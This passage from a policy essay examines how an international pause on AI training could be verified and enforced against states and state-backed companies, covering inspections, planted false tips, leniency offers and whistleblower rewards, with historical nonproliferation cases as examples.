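Police with a warrant can break down the door of the Californian warehouse, but inspectors refused entry to a military base can't force their way in. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants, which would protect against both lax policing at home and foreign overreach. The judge would still depend on the host's soldiers to let inspectors in.

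Baker and colleagues answer that a refusal can itself count as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose a tip leads a rival to think there is a 20% chance of a secret project on a base, and that a guilty state would refuse inspectors 80% of the time, while an innocent one would refuse 20% of the time to protect other military secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance to 50%. If the state instead admits inspectors who would find a real project 90% of the time, and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. An innocent state therefore gains a lot by agreeing in advance how inspectors may visit a base without seeing everything on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules, which let a state cover sensitive equipment.

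Even strong evidence can bring slow consequences. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported North Korea to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions, and the United States negotiated a freeze in 1994. The freeze delayed North Korea's plutonium programme, but the country tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after refusing the inspection. A state that refused inspectors halfway through a six-month AI training run would need to hold them off for only three months to finish it.

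A false tip does much more harm when it concerns a state than when it concerns a company. If somebody lies about the Californian warehouse, a mistaken week-long halt costs about $1.3 million, which the verifier can repay, and prosecutors can charge the liar. If halting a real violation were worth $100 million, the verifier should act on any tip with more than about a 1% chance of being true.

Suppose the tip concerns a military base, and a rival state is considering an air strike on it. If striking an innocent site would do as much harm as striking a real project would do good, the strike is justified only if the tip is more likely true than not. In the example above, a planted tip followed by a refusal from an innocent state would bring the rival exactly to that threshold, even though no secret project existed. Gathering better evidence takes time, so the risk of error lengthens the detection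 lag when the stakes are highest.

Several parties might want to plant a false tip. A third country could hope to set two rivals against each other, and an exile group could hope for an intervention, as some Iraqi exiles did before 2003. The accused state might itself send a false defector to describe a lawful site, so that inspectors would find nothing and distrust the next informant. China threatens to punish people who make false reports to its hotline, but no verifier could punish a foreign intelligence service.

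Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. That makes a planted tip less likely to start a war, but it could also let a guilty state's friends delay the action. A treaty can ease this tradeoff by allowing an inspection after one credible tip but requiring physical evidence or an independent second witness before any use of force, as the Curveball case suggests.

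### Objections to the argument

The argument treats a state as a single violator, but governments are rarely that united. An army may hide a project from its parliament, as the German army sometimes did in the 1920s. The finance ministry may not know why the electricity bill has doubled, and courts or legislators may be willing to protect someone who reports the project to them. All five premises can then hold within the country, and an engineer may do better to report to an inspector general than to a foreign body.

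New leaders have also disclosed or ended secret weapons programmes they inherited. De Klerk disclosed one, Lee Teng-hui closed one within months of taking office in Taiwan, and Boris Yeltsin banned the biological weapons work begun under the Soviet Union. A new government can blame its predecessor and has less to lose by confessing. A treaty could make a standing offer to waive all penalties for any government that reveals an inherited violation within, say, six months of taking office. New leadership isn't essential, since Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme after ruling throughout it, but the offer would have few drawbacks. It would do little against a short project, because if governments change every four years on average, the chance of a change during a given six-month run is about one in eight.

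A second objection is that private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, at least in the United States. Scher would place full-time auditors in the main AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A state starting a secret project would probably have to take people and equipment from those companies, and an auditor would notice if 300 researchers resigned in a month. The companies also have customers, subsidiaries and bank accounts abroad that foreign governments can reach. This is a good reply to the claim that states are beyond all pressure, though it is strongest before the government has moved the staff and chips into its own facilities.

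The strongest objection is that a powerful rival can fill the gaps in the international system by threatening sanctions, offering to lift them, and sheltering and paying informants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on powerful states in this way. It supports independent verification by the United States and China and allows sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of forbidden projects. If both countries honoured the pause, they could act as the outside authority for nearly every other state. Scher and colleagues think the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up with the two countries, which is long enough for sanctions to work. The first premise may therefore hold for most states.

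The threat of sanctions is weakest against the two enforcers themselves, because each could retaliate and each would suspect the other of inventing violations. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to verify the results of national intelligence. Outside pressure can also stop a visible act without ending the programme behind it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site in the Kalahari desert that South Africa had prepared for a nuclear test. Moscow alerted Washington, and Western pressure led South Africa to abandon the test, but it went on to build six bombs.

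A government that wants the pause to work can also run its own scheme at home. China's hotline already has staff, reward money and a procedure for protecting informants, and the ministry could add forbidden AI work to the offences it covers. American legislators could extend the SEC's model to cover such work. These schemes would target companies and rogue officials, who may account for most attempts to cheat. To reassure a rival, a government could let informants report to the verifier and the police at the same time, so that it couldn't quietly bury an inconvenient tip. Refusing to do this would be some evidence that the government wanted to be able to suppress tips, though it might only be worried about secrets.

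### Cases between a company and a state

A company is also hard to reach when its government secretly backs it. Suppose a developer trains a forbidden model in its own data centre, and the ministry that should punish it has privately told it to go ahead. The premises behind leniency and rewards all hold on paper, but in practice the regulator ignores tips and the government can repay any fine. The government can also pardon the managers, removing the threat of prison that repaying fines would normally leave in place. A domestic reward based on fines would then be worth nothing.

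The firm is then most exposed through its foreign business. If it sells shares in New York, rents computing in Europe or buys chips through Singapore, authorities there can fine it, and an informant can report to them instead of to her own regulator. A pause agreement could let any member state fine a company for a violation committed elsewhere and share the money with the informant. Her own government could still charge her with revealing secrets, but it would first have to declare a private company's training run a state secret, which would partly admit its own involvement.

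A nationalised project is harder to reach than a private one. Suppose a government merges two companies' research teams into a defence agency and moves them to a base. If it declares the project, inspectors can treat the agency much like a company and station auditors inside. If it hides the project, the staff fall under secrecy law and lose the protections given to private employees. The best time for informants to come forward is during the transfer, when people know what the new work is for but may not yet have signed anything. Researchers who refuse to move are especially useful because they know about the offer but have no obligations to the agency. A pause law could protect them by stating that an invitation to join forbidden work can never be an official secret. The government might repeal or ignore that law, but it would have to do so before recruiting, and the people it hoped to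 recruit would see it.

Leniency has the most to offer when a state runs its secret project abroad. Suppose a large state pays a smaller one to house its forbidden cluster. The host is then a second conspirator, with its own police, laws and interests. An electrician there who reports the data hall isn't betraying her country's secrets unless her government has adopted them as its own. Inspectors need only the host's consent. And if other governments can threaten the host more easily than they can threaten the large state, they can also offer the host leniency.

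Suppose the host receives $2 billion for hosting the cluster and has a 10% chance of being discovered and losing $10 billion to sanctions. It gains $1 billion on average by staying silent, so persuading it to confess would take a pardon and more than $1 billion in aid. That is a small sum compared with the harm of a rival's secret lead. The patron can raise the sum needed by promising the host more money or military protection, as a developer can indemnify its cloud host, and a host that depends on the patron for its defence may not confess for any amount. The patron could also put the cluster on a military base that it controls, or put a small one inside its embassy, which the host's police may not enter without permission. The host could still report how much electricity the site uses.
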